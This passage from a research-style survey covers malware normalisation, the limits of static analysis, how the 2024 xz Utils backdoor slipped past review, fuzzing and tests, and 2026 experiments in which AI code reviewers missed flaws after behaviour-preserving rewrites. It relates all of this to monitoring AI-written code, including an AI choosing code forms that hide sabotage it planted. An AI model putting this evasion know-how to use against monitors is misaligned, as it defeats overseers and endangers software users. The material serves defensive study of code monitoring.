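A different approach, normalisation, leaves the scanner as it is and simplifies the program first. The normaliser tries to undo whatever the rewriter did, but there may be more than one way to undo it. Suppose a program adds 1 to a number, subtracts 1, adds 2 and subtracts 1. A normaliser can remove the first two steps because they cancel, which leaves "add 2, subtract 1". It could instead remove the last three, which also cancel, and leave "add 1". Both results are correct, but a scanner that compares text would treat them as different programs.

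In *Normalizing Metamorphic Malware Using Term Rewriting*, Walenstein, Mathur and colleagues (2006) address this problem for a virus whose rewriting rules are known. Two years earlier, their group around Arun Lakhotia had argued that a metamorphic virus's own engine could be used against it. They first orient each rule so that it makes the code simpler, usually shorter, which guarantees that a normaliser applying the rules will eventually stop. They then try to ensure that the normaliser reaches the same result whichever rule it applies first.

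Suppose one rule shortens xy to x and another shortens yz to y. If a normaliser applies the first rule to xyz, it gets xz and can go no further. If it applies the second rule instead, it gets xy, which the first rule then shortens to x. Adding a third rule that shortens xz to x makes both routes end at x. A standard method, the Knuth–Bendix procedure, finds such conflicts and adds rules to resolve them. If it finishes, any two forms that the original rules connect have the same standard form, but it may keep adding rules forever.

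Walenstein and colleagues tested the idea on Evol, the virus that rebuilt its constant data in memory. They estimated that their copy could produce at least 10⁶⁸⁶ forms in a single generation. They extracted the virus's rewriting rules by hand and built two normalisers, which they ran on 26 variants from six generations. By the sixth generation, the virus had grown from 2,182 lines to an average of 8,455.

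The first normaliser used 55 rules without resolving the conflicts between them. Its outputs were still more than 98% the same as the normalised original, and an average of only 37 lines differed in the sixth generation. The researchers added rules by hand for the second normaliser, which turned all 26 variants into the same 2,166-line program. The first took between 2.5 and about 11 seconds per variant, and the second took a similar time.

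Some of Evol's rules preserve behaviour only when the program no longer needs the contents of a certain register. Neither normaliser checked this, so each applied a rule wrongly in two or three places. Walenstein and colleagues thought it very unlikely that anyone would have a harmless program that differed from Evol on only three lines. Skipping the check is reasonable for a scanner that looks for one virus, though they didn't run the normalisers on harmless programs. It would be a poor choice for a monitor that has to judge the normalised code itself, because the normaliser may have changed what the code does.

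### Normalising without knowing the engine

Extracting the rules requires a captured engine. Christodorescu, Jha and colleagues built a more general tool, described in *Software Transformations to Improve Malware Detection* (2007), that reverses three common types of rewrite regardless of who applied them. It puts instructions back into their natural order, removes padding that has no effect, and unpacks compressed or encrypted programs by running them in an emulator until they start to execute code they have just written. It then passes the result to an ordinary scanner.

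They made several hundred variants of ten viruses and ran four commercial scanners on them, with and without the tool. The table gives the share detected when the researchers had rewritten 90% of each virus:

| Scanner | Reordered code | Added padding | Either, after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAfee | 40.7% | 25% | 100% |
| Sophos | 10% | 7.5% | 100% |
| Norton | 67% | 69% | 100% |
| ClamAV | 75.5% | 76.5% | 100% |

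Norton and ClamAV did better on the unnormalised files because some of their signatures matched a virus's data, which these rewrites didn't change. The tool also improved detection on 90 packed copies of Netsky and Beagle, but not to 100%. Some signatures depended on where a program starts, which packing had shifted, and ClamAV lacked signatures for some of the unpacked worms.

Christodorescu and colleagues generated the variants with the same types of rewrite that their tool reverses, so the perfect scores show that the tool works as intended but not how it would cope with other rewrites. They report no test of false alarms. The prototype also needed manual help to reassemble programs. Reordering and unpacking took 10 to 20 seconds each, while removing padding took about three minutes.

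Padding takes so long to check because the tool has to examine every stretch of code that might have no effect. It first compares the code with a list of known patterns, then runs it once on random values, which can prove that the code has an effect. If neither gives an answer, it tries a theorem prover and then a model checker, a program that explores possible states up to a limit. Since no procedure can always decide whether code has an effect, the tool removes only what it can prove useless. It may leave some padding in place, but it is designed not to delete working code.

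### Why no standard form works for every program

An ideal normaliser N would always finish, and would turn two programs into the same text exactly when they behave the same. We could then decide whether any two programs P and Q are equivalent by comparing N(P) and N(Q) character by character. Cohen proved that no procedure can decide this for every pair of programs, so N cannot exist.

The Evol result is consistent with this proof. Its normaliser gives the same form to programs that Evol's own rules can turn into one another, which is a much narrower relation than behaving the same. Someone could write an equivalent program from scratch that those rules would never reach, and the normaliser would give it a different form. A real normaliser therefore has to give different forms to some equivalent programs or the same form to some programs that behave differently. When searching for known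 harm, the first error leads to missed cases and the second to false alarms. AI agents that rewrite code before reviewing it face the same choice.

Many individual pairs of programs can still be proved equivalent, as Cohen's theorem allows. In *Detection of Metamorphic and Virtualization-based Malware using Algebraic Specification*, Webster and Malcolm wrote equations that describe what Intel processor instructions do and used them to prove equivalences between code fragments from real metamorphic viruses. One of their simpler examples copies register eax to ecx, then ebx to eax, then ecx to ebx. Applying the equations three times shows that ebx ends with the value eax had at the start, so any other fragment that gives the same result has the same effect on ebx. A full proof of equivalence has to compare the final values of every register and memory location that either fragment could change.

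### When reading the code is not enough

All of these methods except the unpacking step are static analysis, meaning they analyse a program without running it. In *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection*, Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007) accepted that detectors like the 2005 one were highly effective against the malware of the time, but objected that malware writers had not been trying to defeat such detectors.

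They showed that someone can rewrite a program so that it runs as before, but a static tool must solve an NP-hard problem, for which no fast general solution is known, to work out exactly what it does. This is because a running program follows one path with actual values, while a static tool has to account for every possible path and value. When they applied rewrites of this general type to three well-known worms, an advanced static detector no longer recognised any of them. The method worked on real programs, whereas cryptographic obfuscation, which offers much stronger guarantees, is too slow for everyday software.

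Moser and colleagues considered flagging any program that shows signs of having been disguised. They warned that this would cause false alarms, because companies also disguise programs for legitimate reasons, such as protecting intellectual property. A company that requires plain code from its own AI can largely avoid this problem. If it wants to hide its methods from competitors, it can disguise the program after the monitor has cleared it.

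Moser and colleagues also observed that these limits matter less for finding bugs in benign programs, because the programmers aren't trying to resist analysis. The same static analyser may therefore be excellent at finding an AI's mistakes but much weaker at catching sabotage that the AI is trying to hide.

They concluded that static analysis needs to be combined with dynamic analysis, which examines a program as it runs. Most disguises stop working once the code executes, because the processor has to carry out the real instructions. If a trigger never occurs during the run, static analysis can still find the code it would activate, even when it can't determine exactly what that code would do.

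A detector can also alternate between the two methods. Christodorescu and colleagues pointed out that it only has to identify malicious code before the code does damage, not before the program starts. It could let a program run until it has unpacked itself, then pause it and normalise the unpacked code, although they had not yet found a way to do this efficiently enough for general use. Roundy and Miller later built a similar tool for malware analysts, described in *Hybrid Analysis and Control of Malware*. The tool combines static and dynamic techniques to analyse code before it executes, including code that the program unpacks or overwrites during the run, and lets the analyst choose which parts to monitor as they run.

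## The xz Utils backdoor of 2024

Static analysis can find code even if its trigger never occurs, but only in the files it analyzes. In February 2024 a trusted contributor to xz Utils, a set of compression tools used across Linux, added a backdoor, which is hidden code that gives its owner access to other people's machines. Part of the backdoor was in files that reviewers do not read as code, and the rest was not in the repository, where they would have looked for it.

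### How the backdoor got in

Lasse Collin designed the xz file format with others and maintained the software as an unpaid hobby. A contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending harmless patches in October 2021. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) records how other correspondents, probably invented, then complained on the mailing list about slow progress and pressed Collin to hand over control. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the repository directly, and from March 2023 also built and published releases.

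The parts of the backdoor received very different amounts of review. In June 2023 someone called Hans Jansen proposed letting the library choose the fastest version of a function when a program starts. Collin reviewed the proposal closely enough to rework some of it. The change was a plausible improvement and may have been innocent, but the backdoor later depended on it.

On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan merged binary test files that contained the backdoor's compiled code. Testing a decompressor requires such files, some of them deliberately damaged. A note that predated Jia Tan's involvement explained that people had made many of them by hand and that they had no better "source code". Reviewers therefore had no readable text to check and no obvious reason to be suspicious.

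The instructions for building that code into the library were only in the release package, the archive of source files that many distributions download. Release packages routinely contain generated files that are not in the project's Git repository, which records every change to the source. Jia Tan altered one of these files. In a statement on the project's website, Collin confirms that Jia Tan created and signed both affected packages, versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. Collin adds that the trigger code was never in Git and that the test files are harmless without it.

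Anyone who read the C source in Git would therefore have found no working backdoor, and building from Git would have produced a library without the backdoor. A code monitor that checked each change to the repository would not have found a working backdoor either.

The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, which Linux servers use for remote logins. OpenSSH does not use xz, but Debian, Fedora and some other distributions modify it to work with systemd, the software that starts services. The modified OpenSSH loaded systemd's library, which loaded xz's compression library. The compression library could then replace the function that checks login keys, which would have let the attacker run any command on an affected server without logging in.

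### A login that took half a second longer

Andres Freund, a PostgreSQL developer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on some Debian machines were using a lot of processor time. There were also errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, compared attempts to log in as a user who did not exist:

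| xz library | Server's answer | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Without the backdoor | Permission denied | 0.299 seconds |
| With the backdoor | Permission denied | 0.807 seconds |

The login gives the same answers with the backdoor but takes 2.7 times as long. Freund traced the delay to the backdoor's search through lists of function names in memory for the function it would replace. The search ran during ordinary logins, without any request from the attacker.

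Freund published the finding on 29 March 2024, 34 days after the release of version 5.6.0. The affected versions had reached Debian's development branches and the Fedora 40 beta, but few stable systems.

Behavioural detection succeeded here, but partly by luck. The Intercept (2024) reports that Freund spotted the backdoor inadvertently. Slow logins usually have harmless causes, so a monitor that flagged every half-second delay would raise many false alarms. The delay was also easy to miss because it did not appear when Freund first started the server by hand, which Freund took to be a countermeasure against analysis.

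Red Hat's distributions had begun to show Valgrind errors on 4 March, but this earlier warning did not expose the backdoor. Jia Tan first published a supposed fix, which Cox's timeline calls an effective misdirection, then stopped the errors by changing the backdoor itself. Others had seen the errors but trusted the attacker to explain them. A company takes a similar risk when it asks an AI to explain an anomaly in the AI's own code.

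A run-time monitor could have caught the backdoor without luck by using a narrower rule that forbids a compression library from redirecting the function that checks login keys. Such a library has no legitimate reason to do this, and this one did it as the server started, whether or not the attacker ever connected. The monitor would not have needed to know the attacker's secret, but somebody would have had to think of the rule in advance.

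### Why tests could not set it off

The backdoor ran commands only for someone who logged in with a specific key (Malka, 2025, *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*). Such keys come in pairs, with a public half that can check a request and a private half that is needed to make one that passes. Even an analyst with a complete copy of the backdoor therefore cannot work out an input that the original will accept. Nobody has seen the attacker send any code through the backdoor, so what the attacker planned to run is unknown (*XZ Utils Backdoor*).

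A much simpler trigger, such as a secret number, can also be out of reach of trial and error. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible values. At a billion tests per second, trying all of them takes this long:

| Length of trigger | Possible values | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 65,536 | Less than a ten-thousandth of a second |
| 32 bits | 4.3 billion | 4.3 seconds |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 585 years |
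| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.1 × 10²² years |

For 64 bits, the tester would need about 292 years on average, half the time it takes to try every possibility. Ten minutes of testing would have about a 1 in 31 million chance of success. A billion tests per second is also a generous assumption, since Freund's login attempts took 0.3 seconds each even without the backdoor.

### What coverage and fuzzing can establish

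Developers usually measure tests by their coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during testing. Low coverage is useful information, because nobody has seen what the remaining lines do. High coverage is weaker evidence than it seems, because a line that works in a test can still misbehave on other inputs. The one-line summation formula reaches 100% coverage with a single test at n = 1, yet it overflows on large inputs. Similarly, a line that compares a password with a secret value runs on every wrong guess, so tests can cover it without ever trying the secret value.

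Fuzzing means feeding a program many generated inputs. A modern fuzzer alters existing inputs at random, records which parts of the program each one reaches, and keeps those that reach something new to alter further. This can take fewer guesses than the arithmetic in the table suggests. Suppose a program compares an eight-byte password one byte at a time and takes a new path after each correct byte. A fuzzer that detects each new path would need at most 8 × 256 = 2,048 guesses instead of 2⁶⁴. A cryptographic check doesn't reveal partial progress, because a nearly correct signature fails in the same way as a random one.

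*Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) reports that OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects, had helped fix more than 10,000 vulnerabilities by August 2023. But OSS-Fuzz looks mainly for crashes and memory errors, and a well-made backdoor causes neither.

Their own tool, Lily, uses a fuzzer to look for backdoors. It runs the old and new versions of a program and records which types of operating-system request each input triggers, such as opening a file or starting another program. Lily raises an alarm only if an input triggers a combination of request types that is unusual for the new version and that the old version does not produce on the same input. In one real attack, a file-transfer server called vsFTPd opened a command line with full privileges to anyone whose username contained ":)". The fuzzer eventually generated such a name, and Lily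 narrowed 1,407 changed lines to seven suspicious ones.

Kokkonis and colleagues tested Lily on 13 backdoors, three from real attacks and ten made for research, allowing ten minutes per run. Lily raised an alarm in 90% of runs on single backdoored changes and 83% of runs on backdoored releases. It raised false alarms in 0.2% of runs on harmless changes and 4.3% of runs on harmless releases. Forty of the 43 false alarms on releases came from two versions of one sound library. Requiring both conditions greatly reduced false alarms. On single changes, the rate would have been 14% if Lily had flagged everything unusual and 10% if it had flagged everything new.

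These are good figures for a behavioural detector. If one change in 10,000 were sabotage and Lily caught 90% of it, about one alarm in 23 would be correct, compared with one in 106 for the imaginary monitor at the start. But the xz backdoor was not among the 13, and Kokkonis and colleagues cite its cryptographic check as an example of what can stop a fuzzer from triggering a backdoor. They give no hard guarantees. Across 337 code changes in 12 projects, their fuzzer reached only about 32% of the changed lines on average, mostly because the projects' fuzzing set-ups were old or incomplete.

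They also suggest that hard-to-reach code can attract attention in coverage reports, and that this may be why the xz attackers interfered with fuzzing. Jia Tan redirected OSS-Fuzz's bug reports in March 2023, and in July disabled a feature in the fuzzing builds that the backdoor later used. According to Cox's timeline, the second change may have been innocuous on its own. In any case, a fuzzer that built xz from Git would have tested a program without the backdoor.

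### Comparing the package with the source

Several defences discussed after the attack do not require anyone to recognise bad code. The most obvious is to check that a release package matches what is in Git. Malka argues that a simple comparison doesn't work in practice, because packages often differ from the repository for good reasons. For example, they may include ready-made manuals or scripts that spare users from installing extra tools. A monitor that flagged every difference would mostly flag legitimate ones. *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* calls checking these differences by hand hard and boring, and argues that people should spend the time on the source.

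A cleaner solution is to make packages reproducible, as the PostgreSQL project does, so that anyone can generate one from the source and check that it is identical to the official one. But each project has to arrange this for itself, and Malka expects adoption to be slow.

Malka's alternative is to build the program twice, once from the release package and once from Git, and compare the results. An added backdoor should change the finished library, while harmless additions to the package should not. The comparison has to use the kind of build the attacker is targeting. Freund found that the malicious script acted only when someone was building a Debian or RPM package (Fedora uses RPM), so on Malka's own distribution, NixOS, the two builds could have matched even though the release package was malicious.

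Another proposal restricts what each stage of a build can access. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) describes a sandbox that separates the stages, and finds that it would have kept the xz backdoor out of the library. If the stage that builds the library cannot use a test file, the sandbox doesn't need to determine whether that file is malicious.

Developers disagreed about how much these checks would have helped. In a message quoted in *Re: Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024), from a Debian mailing list, Vincent Bernat argued that if Debian had built from Git, the attacker would have put the missing part in Git too. The reply was that more developers build and test from Git, so someone might have noticed sooner. Comparing a package with its source forces an attacker to put malicious code where reviewers look, but they may still miss it.

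According to *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*, Debian's own Git service held 93% of its source packages by October 2025. Nothing ensured that those repositories matched what Debian distributed, although a tool for uploading straight from Git was becoming more popular. Matching packages to Git is also difficult at scale. A monthly report from the Reproducible Builds project (2026) summarises a study of 2,984 popular Python packages. Matching by version labels appeared to work for 85% of them, but the rest left auditors with more than 10.3 million changes to examine. VCAligner, a tool that matches contents instead, cut the total to under 65,000.

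### Reproducible builds by 2026

A build is reproducible if the same source always produces the same finished program, bit for bit. *Reproducible Builds* (Lamb and Zacchiroli, 2021) explains that independent builders can then compare their results. If one builder's machine has inserted something, its result will differ from the others.

Reproducible builds would not by themselves have exposed the xz backdoor. Malka notes that xz already builds reproducibly, so independent builders who started from the same altered package should all have produced the same compromised library. Reproducible builds help detect tampering that happens while source code is being turned into a program, but they don't show that the source is safe.

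Debian made reproducibility a requirement in May 2026. Gevers (2026), in *bits from the release team*, announced that Debian's software now keeps new packages out of the branch that becomes the next release if others cannot reproduce them, and blocks existing packages that stop being reproducible. Gevers's follow-up, *Re: bits from the release team* (2026), allows for exceptions. Reproducibility was already common before the rule. Among packages that are the same on every type of processor, 23,371 passed and 414 failed, a success rate of about 98% (Sibaud, 2026, *Reproductibilité obligatoire, tests de paquets binaires et nouvelle architecture*).

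A reproducible build can also stop being reproducible over time. F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android apps, rebuilds apps before publishing them. The July report from Reproducible Builds describes an attempt to rebuild 18,904 app versions that had once passed this check. Of these, 17% could no longer be built, mostly because components had disappeared. Of the rest, 94% were identical to the originals, so about 78% of all the versions could still be verified.

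Python is much further behind, although AI developers rely on it heavily. Cannon (2026) writes in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI* that Python's main package index still has no defined way to do reproducible builds. In a study of 12,180 popular releases, which the July report also summarises, two automatic rebuilding tools produced identical files in only 15.4% and 19.1% of their rebuilds.

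That study then normalised the files before comparing them, and established equivalence for 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds that had used equivalent source. The study's tool records how it reached each result so that people can check it. Like any normaliser, though, it can miss a malicious change if its rules ignore a difference that matters.

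## The 2026 experiment on AI reviewers and rewritten code

Checking a release package against its source forces a saboteur to put harmful code in the source, where reviewers will read it. Many of those reviewers are now AI agents. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such agents still find a flaw after someone rewrites the code without changing what it does.

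The experiment was meant to help protect software. Attackers can use AI agents to search public code for flaws, and a company that can't afford to search its own code might gain time by publishing it in a form that makes those agents fail more often. A code monitor that fails in the same way could miss sabotage.

The idea came from a chance observation that an agent's results often changed between neighbouring versions of the same project, even when both contained the same flaw. In one example, the agent found the flaw in one version of the networking library Mongoose. A developer then made a small, routine improvement to the code's layout, which didn't change its behaviour. In the next version, the agent followed a false lead until its budget ran out.

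### How the experiment worked

The tasks came from *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark of 1,507 real flaws in 188 open-source projects, collected from the records of the fuzzing service OSS-Fuzz. Most are memory errors in C and C++ programs, such as reading past the end of a list. Each task has two builds of the program, from just before and just after the developers fixed the flaw, both with checks that crash the program when it misuses memory. The agent has to write an input that crashes the first build but not the second. Zhu and colleagues used the hardest setting, in which the agent receives the code but no description of the flaw.

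To find realistic edits, the researchers started with 702,062 changes that developers had made to real projects. They kept 2,047 substantial changes to C and C++ code and sorted them into 48 recurring kinds, such as routine improvements to a program's structure, reliability or speed. They tested the 21 most common. A language model applied each kind of edit to each project without knowing where the flaw was. The typical edit changed about 150 to 7,200 lines, depending on the kind.

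After each edit, the researchers rebuilt the program, ran its own tests and replayed the known crash input. Passing the tests doesn't prove that the edited program is equivalent to the original, but the replay matters more here because it confirms that the flaw is still present. The flaw could still be harder to trigger than before, since an edit might block other inputs that used to cause the crash.

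### What happened to the success rates

Zhu and colleagues tested six combinations of a language model and a tool that lets the model read files and run commands. Each attempt could cost up to $2 or take up to 100 steps. The table gives average success rates, with all 21 kinds of edit counted equally:

| Model and tool | Original code | Rewritten code | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
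| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 63% | 37% | 42% |
| GPT-6 Sol, Codex | 53% | 32% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 27% | 18% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek Harness | 27% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 17% | 12% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3, Claude Code | 10% | 6% | 38% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from 63.3% to 36.8%, and the mean over all six combinations fell from 32.8% to 20.4%. For comparison, the researchers also tried six artificial edits of the kind used in earlier studies, which cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate to 49.7% on average. A few of the natural edits raised the success rate of at least one Claude Code combination. The researchers did not test some of the highest-ranked systems, such as Claude Mythos, because few people had access to them.

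The results probably come from about 20 tasks. The paper's appendix describes a selection of 186 tasks, but its table of edit sizes lists only 17 or 18 programs for each kind of edit. Every success rate on the original code is a multiple of one thirtieth, which fits 10 or 20 tasks with three attempts at each. With 20 tasks, one task going from always solved to never solved would lower the success rate by five percentage points. The overall fall is too large and consistent to come from one or two tasks, but small differences between models mean little.

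How the researchers chose the tasks matters more. To save money, they kept only tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved on the original code, using more reasoning than in the main test. Suppose half the forms of any program are easy for an agent and half are impossible, by chance. If we keep only programs whose original form is easy, the agent's success rate starts at 100% and falls to 50% after any rewrite, even though rewriting makes code no harder on average.

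Selection may explain some of the measured fall. When the researchers applied four of the edits in reverse, on four tasks, success fell from 50% to between 0% and 33%, as we would expect if the original forms happened to suit the agent. But selection is unlikely to explain the whole fall. The other five combinations were not used to choose the tasks, and they also lost 30% to 40% of their successes. Selection could still have affected them, though, because a form that suits one model may well suit another.

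Either explanation is a problem for monitors. If detection depends on chance features of the code's text, an author who can write many equivalent versions needs only one that the reviewer misses.

### More money, more reasoning and more attempts

The researchers then gave GPT-5.6 Sol more resources and tested it on six edits that had already hurt its performance especially badly. Raising the budget from $2 to $8 per attempt helped a little, but success on the rewritten code remained 19.8 points lower than on the original. More reasoning raised success on the original code from 20% with no reasoning to 63.3% at high effort, but success on the rewritten code never exceeded 33.2%. At maximum effort, the gap was still 25.1 points. The budget stayed at $2 in the reasoning test, so longer reasoning left less money for everything else.

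Zhu and colleagues also averaged the results over one, three, six and nine runs. The gap stayed between 32.8 and 34.8 points, so a few unlucky runs cannot explain it. But these averages don't show how often at least one of nine runs would find a flaw, which would matter to a company that can afford several reviewers. Nine runs would find about 96% of the flaws in the rewritten code if each run had an independent 30% chance of finding each flaw, but only 30% if the agent found the same flaws every time. The true figure is probably somewhere in between.

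An analysis of 109 failed runs on six tasks suggests why a larger budget helped so little. The agent used up its budget in only 20% of them. In the other 80%, it wrote an input that triggered no flaw and then stopped. Failed runs were also shorter, averaging 7,091 tokens (the pieces of text a model produces), compared with 8,685 for successful runs.

### Letting the agent rewrite the code first

An agent that has trouble with rewritten code could try to simplify the code before looking for flaws, which amounts to informal normalisation. Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol a separate budget for this step. When they also told it which edit they had applied, it recovered 25.9 points on artificial edits but only 3.5 on natural ones, and its success on the naturally edited code stayed 30.1 points below the original level. (The artificial edits in this test must have been unusually harmful ones,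 since all six together had cost only 13.6 points on average.)

Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, found that trying to restore disguised code before working on it can do harm. They asked seven models to translate short programs, disguised in five ways, into Python. The two strongest models still translated about 90% correctly. When GPT-4.1 first tried to restore the original code, it repaired 70% of the cases that the disguise had broken but spoiled 8% of those it had been handling correctly. The second group was much larger, so the model's overall success rate fell from 90.0% to 86.8%.

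At those rates, restoring the code improves results overall only if the disguise makes the model fail on more than about 11% of the programs it could otherwise handle. Natural edits made GPT-5.6 Sol fail on 42% of those programs, so restoration could have helped a lot. The obstacle was probably that the agent couldn't tell what to restore. A natural edit leaves code that any competent programmer might have written, without the oddities that usually let a model recognise and remove an artificial edit.

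This also weakens the defence of requiring plain code from a company's own AI, because the natural edits are plain code.

### Why other studies found smaller losses

*A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a larger experiment run two months earlier, found much less damage. Agents had to repair known bugs in 54 tasks. The experiment covered four models, two tools and two collections of tasks, for a total of 16 configurations. Each agent attempted each task 20 times on the original code and once on each of 20 randomly rewritten versions, for more than 17,000 runs in all. The average success rate fell in 13 of the 16 configurations, but never by more than 6.7 percentage points, and the fall was statistically significant in only six.

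The type of edit explains part of the difference. Mahmud and colleagues used local, artificial edits, and Zhu and colleagues also found that such edits did less harm. But GPT-5.6 Sol still lost 13.6 points on them, about twice the largest loss that Mahmud and colleagues measured.

Much of the rest may come from what the agents knew. A repair agent receives a description of the bug, while the agents in Zhu's experiment received only the code. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence that this matters. It tested how well ten models could find and explain flaws in 100 small test programs, before and after rewriting. The score, out of 100, counts a detected flaw only if the model also gives the right cause. Without a hint, the average score fell from about 53 to 27 after rewriting. When the prompt named the type of flaw to look for, it fell from about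 62 to 48. A monitor looking for sabotage rarely has such a hint, so in this respect it is closer to Zhu's agents.

In *A Jagged Frontier*, the losses also depended on how each model was used. On the same tasks, Qwen lost 0.2 points with one tool and 5.5 with another. Three tasks accounted for about two-thirds of the largest loss. Some agents noticed that the code looked odd, found the edits in the project's history and restored the earlier version. A code monitor with access to the history could do the same, but not when the AI's first version is already in the misleading form.

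Earlier in 2026, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues tested 13 model configurations on 16 small Python puzzles (*Capture the Flags*). In each puzzle, the agent has to exploit a deliberate weakness to recover a secret text. Agents solved 98% of the original puzzles and 88% to 97% after a single light edit. The heaviest rewriting cut the success rate to below 30%.

These puzzles are far smaller than the projects in CyberGym, which may be why light edits had so little effect. In *Capture the Flags*, 97.9% of failures occurred because the agent reached its limit of 200,000 tokens, so a higher limit might have helped, whereas most of Zhu's failed agents stopped early. A heavily disguised puzzle makes it obvious that there is more work to do, but a natural edit doesn't, so an agent may settle on a wrong explanation. Extra reasoning did not solve the problem in either experiment. Honarvar and colleagues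 found that it had little effect on success, even on the heavily rewritten puzzles.

### Rewrites that made flaws easier to find

Rewriting does not always make detection worse. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, gave 15 language models 565 files with known flaws, in four programming languages, before and after many kinds of rewriting. A model succeeded if it reported the right type of flaw. The table gives the share of all comparisons in which rewriting changed the outcome:

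| Language | Found before, missed after | Missed before, found after |
|---|---|---|
| Solidity (used for blockchain contracts) | 10.7% | 8.1% |
| C++ | 9.2% | 6.4% |
| C | 8.4% | 7.1% |
| Python | 7.5% | 6.7% |

On average, the gains nearly cancel the losses, but some kinds of rewriting did much more harm. Li and colleagues think that rewriting sometimes removes misleading surface clues from the code.

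The choice of files probably explains much of the disagreement with Zhu's experiment. Li and colleagues included flaws whether or not a model had already found them, and most models initially found fewer than 30% of the flaws in the C, C++ and Python files, which left plenty of room for improvement. Zhu's experiment started with tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol was known to be able to solve, so the model's success rate had little room to rise.

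Another reason for caution is that Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to rewrite the files. If GPT-4o accidentally changed the code's behaviour as often as it did in Dristi and Dwyer's test, some of the files no longer contained quite the same flaw.

They also tested two coding agents, GitHub Copilot and Codex, on 40 files whose results had changed most in the main experiment. The agents generally found more flaws than the plain language models, both before and after rewriting, but rewriting still improved some of their results and worsened others.

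### Whether a better reviewer is also a steadier one

*SoK* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a review of security research on AI and code, reports an experiment that found little relationship between a reviewer's accuracy on ordinary code and how well it copes with rewritten code. The experiment compared six language models with an older, specialised detector. All six models did about equally well on ordinary code, but when the researchers rewrote the code, GPT-4o's accuracy changed by only about 4% on average, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's and Llama 4's changed by about 19%.

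Seven systems are too few to rule out a relationship. The language models also all scored between 0.61 and 0.66 on ordinary code, on a scale from 0 to 1, so a relationship would have been hard to see. The specialised detector scored 0.85 and was the second steadiest.

In Zhu's experiment, the six combinations found between 10% and 63% of the flaws before rewriting, and rewriting did not change their ranking. The two best reviewers lost the largest shares of their successes but still found more flaws in rewritten code than the others did. A company needs to know how many flaws a monitor finds in rewritten code. On this evidence, a monitor's accuracy on ordinary code is a useful guide to that when the differences between monitors are large. When two monitors have similar accuracy, only a test on rewritten code can show which is better.

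### Proof and suspicion

An agent in Zhu's experiment had to produce a working crash, which is much harder than becoming suspicious enough to raise an alarm, which is all a monitor needs to do. Wang, Shi and colleagues cite research in which human experts needed about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report. Some of the agents that failed may therefore have suspected the right code but been unable to build the input, and we can't tell how many from the success rates.

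Li and colleagues' data give some support to this hope. When they counted any reported flaw as a success, even the wrong one, the success rate rose by roughly 40% on average. Rewriting the code rarely lowered this rate and raised it for most models. One model flagged 39% of the C files before one kind of rewriting and 80% after it.

But every one of those files contained a flaw, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The *SoK* review also tested harmless code. Under one kind of rewriting, three of the language models became more likely to call code vulnerable, and the other three became less likely to. The rise that Li and colleagues measured may therefore reflect a tendency to flag strange-looking code, which would also produce false alarms on harmless code.

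A correct alarm can also mislead engineers about where the flaw is. Lu and colleagues found that 30.3% of correct verdicts were based on a wrong explanation. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called a function vulnerable but blamed the wrong line and praised the faulty one as good practice, so an engineer who followed its report would have left the flaw in place.

Adding more reviewers doesn't solve this if the same plausible argument can persuade them all. In *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), more than 80 AI agents, including some instructed to attack the claim, unanimously agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a serious flaw. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist. The same paper reports that the software project curl closed its reward scheme for bug reports after AI-generated submissions drove the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

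Requiring a working crash eliminates nearly all such false alarms, but in Zhu's experiment it also left the reviewer highly sensitive to how the code was written. Accepting suspicion alone makes rewriting less of a problem, but it makes false alarms a much bigger problem because nearly all changes are harmless.

### What carries over to sabotage

The flaws in Zhu's experiment were accidental, and the model that edited the code didn't know where they were. An AI that had planted a flaw would know, and could choose a form of the code that helps hide it. For this reason, Mahmud and colleagues describe the losses from their random edits as lower bounds. Zhu's edits probably also understate the loss, but the choice of tasks pushes the measured loss up.

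A monitor that checks each change as it arrives has one large advantage over these agents: it can concentrate on the new lines, while they had to search an entire project for a flaw that could have been there for years. It can also check whether the change does what its author said it would do. Sabotage may have no innocent reason to be there, like the line someone slipped into Linux in 2003. This advantage shrinks when an AI writes a whole project at once or spreads the harmful part over many changes.

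Detection also depends on the kind of harm. A memory error makes a specially built program crash, so an agent can check its own answer. Sabotage that quietly produces wrong figures causes no such crash, so a reviewer would have to know the right figures to catch it.

A closer test for a monitor would rewrite deliberate sabotage and mix it with harmless changes so that researchers could count false alarms. Kokkonis and colleagues' evaluation of the backdoor detector Lily mixed deliberate sabotage with harmless changes but did not rewrite the sabotage. They also measured how much code a person would have to read after an alarm. On backdoored releases that differed from the previous version by up to 2.1 million lines, Lily's reports averaged between one and 12 lines, and every report pointed to code that revealed the backdoor. Rewriting a backdoor into an equivalent form would not remove the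 unusual requests that Lily looks for, though it might make the backdoor harder for the fuzzer to trigger.

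## Malicious code written by AI agents in 2026, and what caught it

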